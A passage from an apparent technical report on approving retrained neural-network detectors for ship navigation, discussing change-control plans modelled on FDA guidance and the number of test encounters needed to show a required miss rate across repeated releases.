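Newer proposals address a different kind of change, in which the developer retrains the network ashore and releases a fixed version. Lee and colleagues offer a safety-case pattern for updates, in which developers link claims to live measurements, a government or accredited body validates each version, and a registry keeps the approved versions. Their case study is a system that evaluates government tenders, which has little in common with ship navigation.

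The US Food and Drug Administration went further in December 2024, when it finalised guidance on predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, a manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their likely effects. The agency reviews the plan with the medical device, and changes that follow the plan then need no new submission. The EU AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems, but that provision does not apply directly to marine equipment.

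A plan for a ship's detector could allow retraining on new voyages with the same network design, cameras and ODD. It would set the pass marks in advance, both overall and for the worst condition, and require the new version to run silently alongside the old one for some weeks. The owner would keep the old weights on board so the ship could revert to them. A new camera height, a wider ODD or an unattended bridge would fall outside the plan and need fresh approval. If crews discover a dangerous fault in the meantime, the owner can narrow the ODD the same day without changing the weights.

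Approval in advance saves paperwork, but the developer must still show that the new version meets the required miss rate. Ten ships with 200 critical encounters a year each collect 500 in a quarter. Demonstrating a miss rate of 1 in 4,000 takes 11,982, so the evidence would have to come almost entirely from stored recordings. Each release also gives an inadequate network another chance to pass by luck. If the flag administration tightened the test each time, using the rule given earlier for repeated attempts, the fourth version would need about 23,000 encounters without a miss. A developer releasing a version every three months would reach the fourth within a year of the first approval, which is a good reason to combine fixes into fewer releases.
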